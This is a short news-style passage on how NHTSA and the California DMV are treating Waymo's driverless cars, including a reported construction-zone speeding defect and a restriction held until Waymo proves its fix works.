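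American regulators have judged Waymo by its cars' behaviour. NHTSA's June report treats driving at speed through a construction zone as a safety defect because it makes collisions more likely, although the report records no collisions. The DMV told KQED for *'Hazard to Public Safety'* that California's restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows that its corrective action works. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, and it has not said when it will decide.
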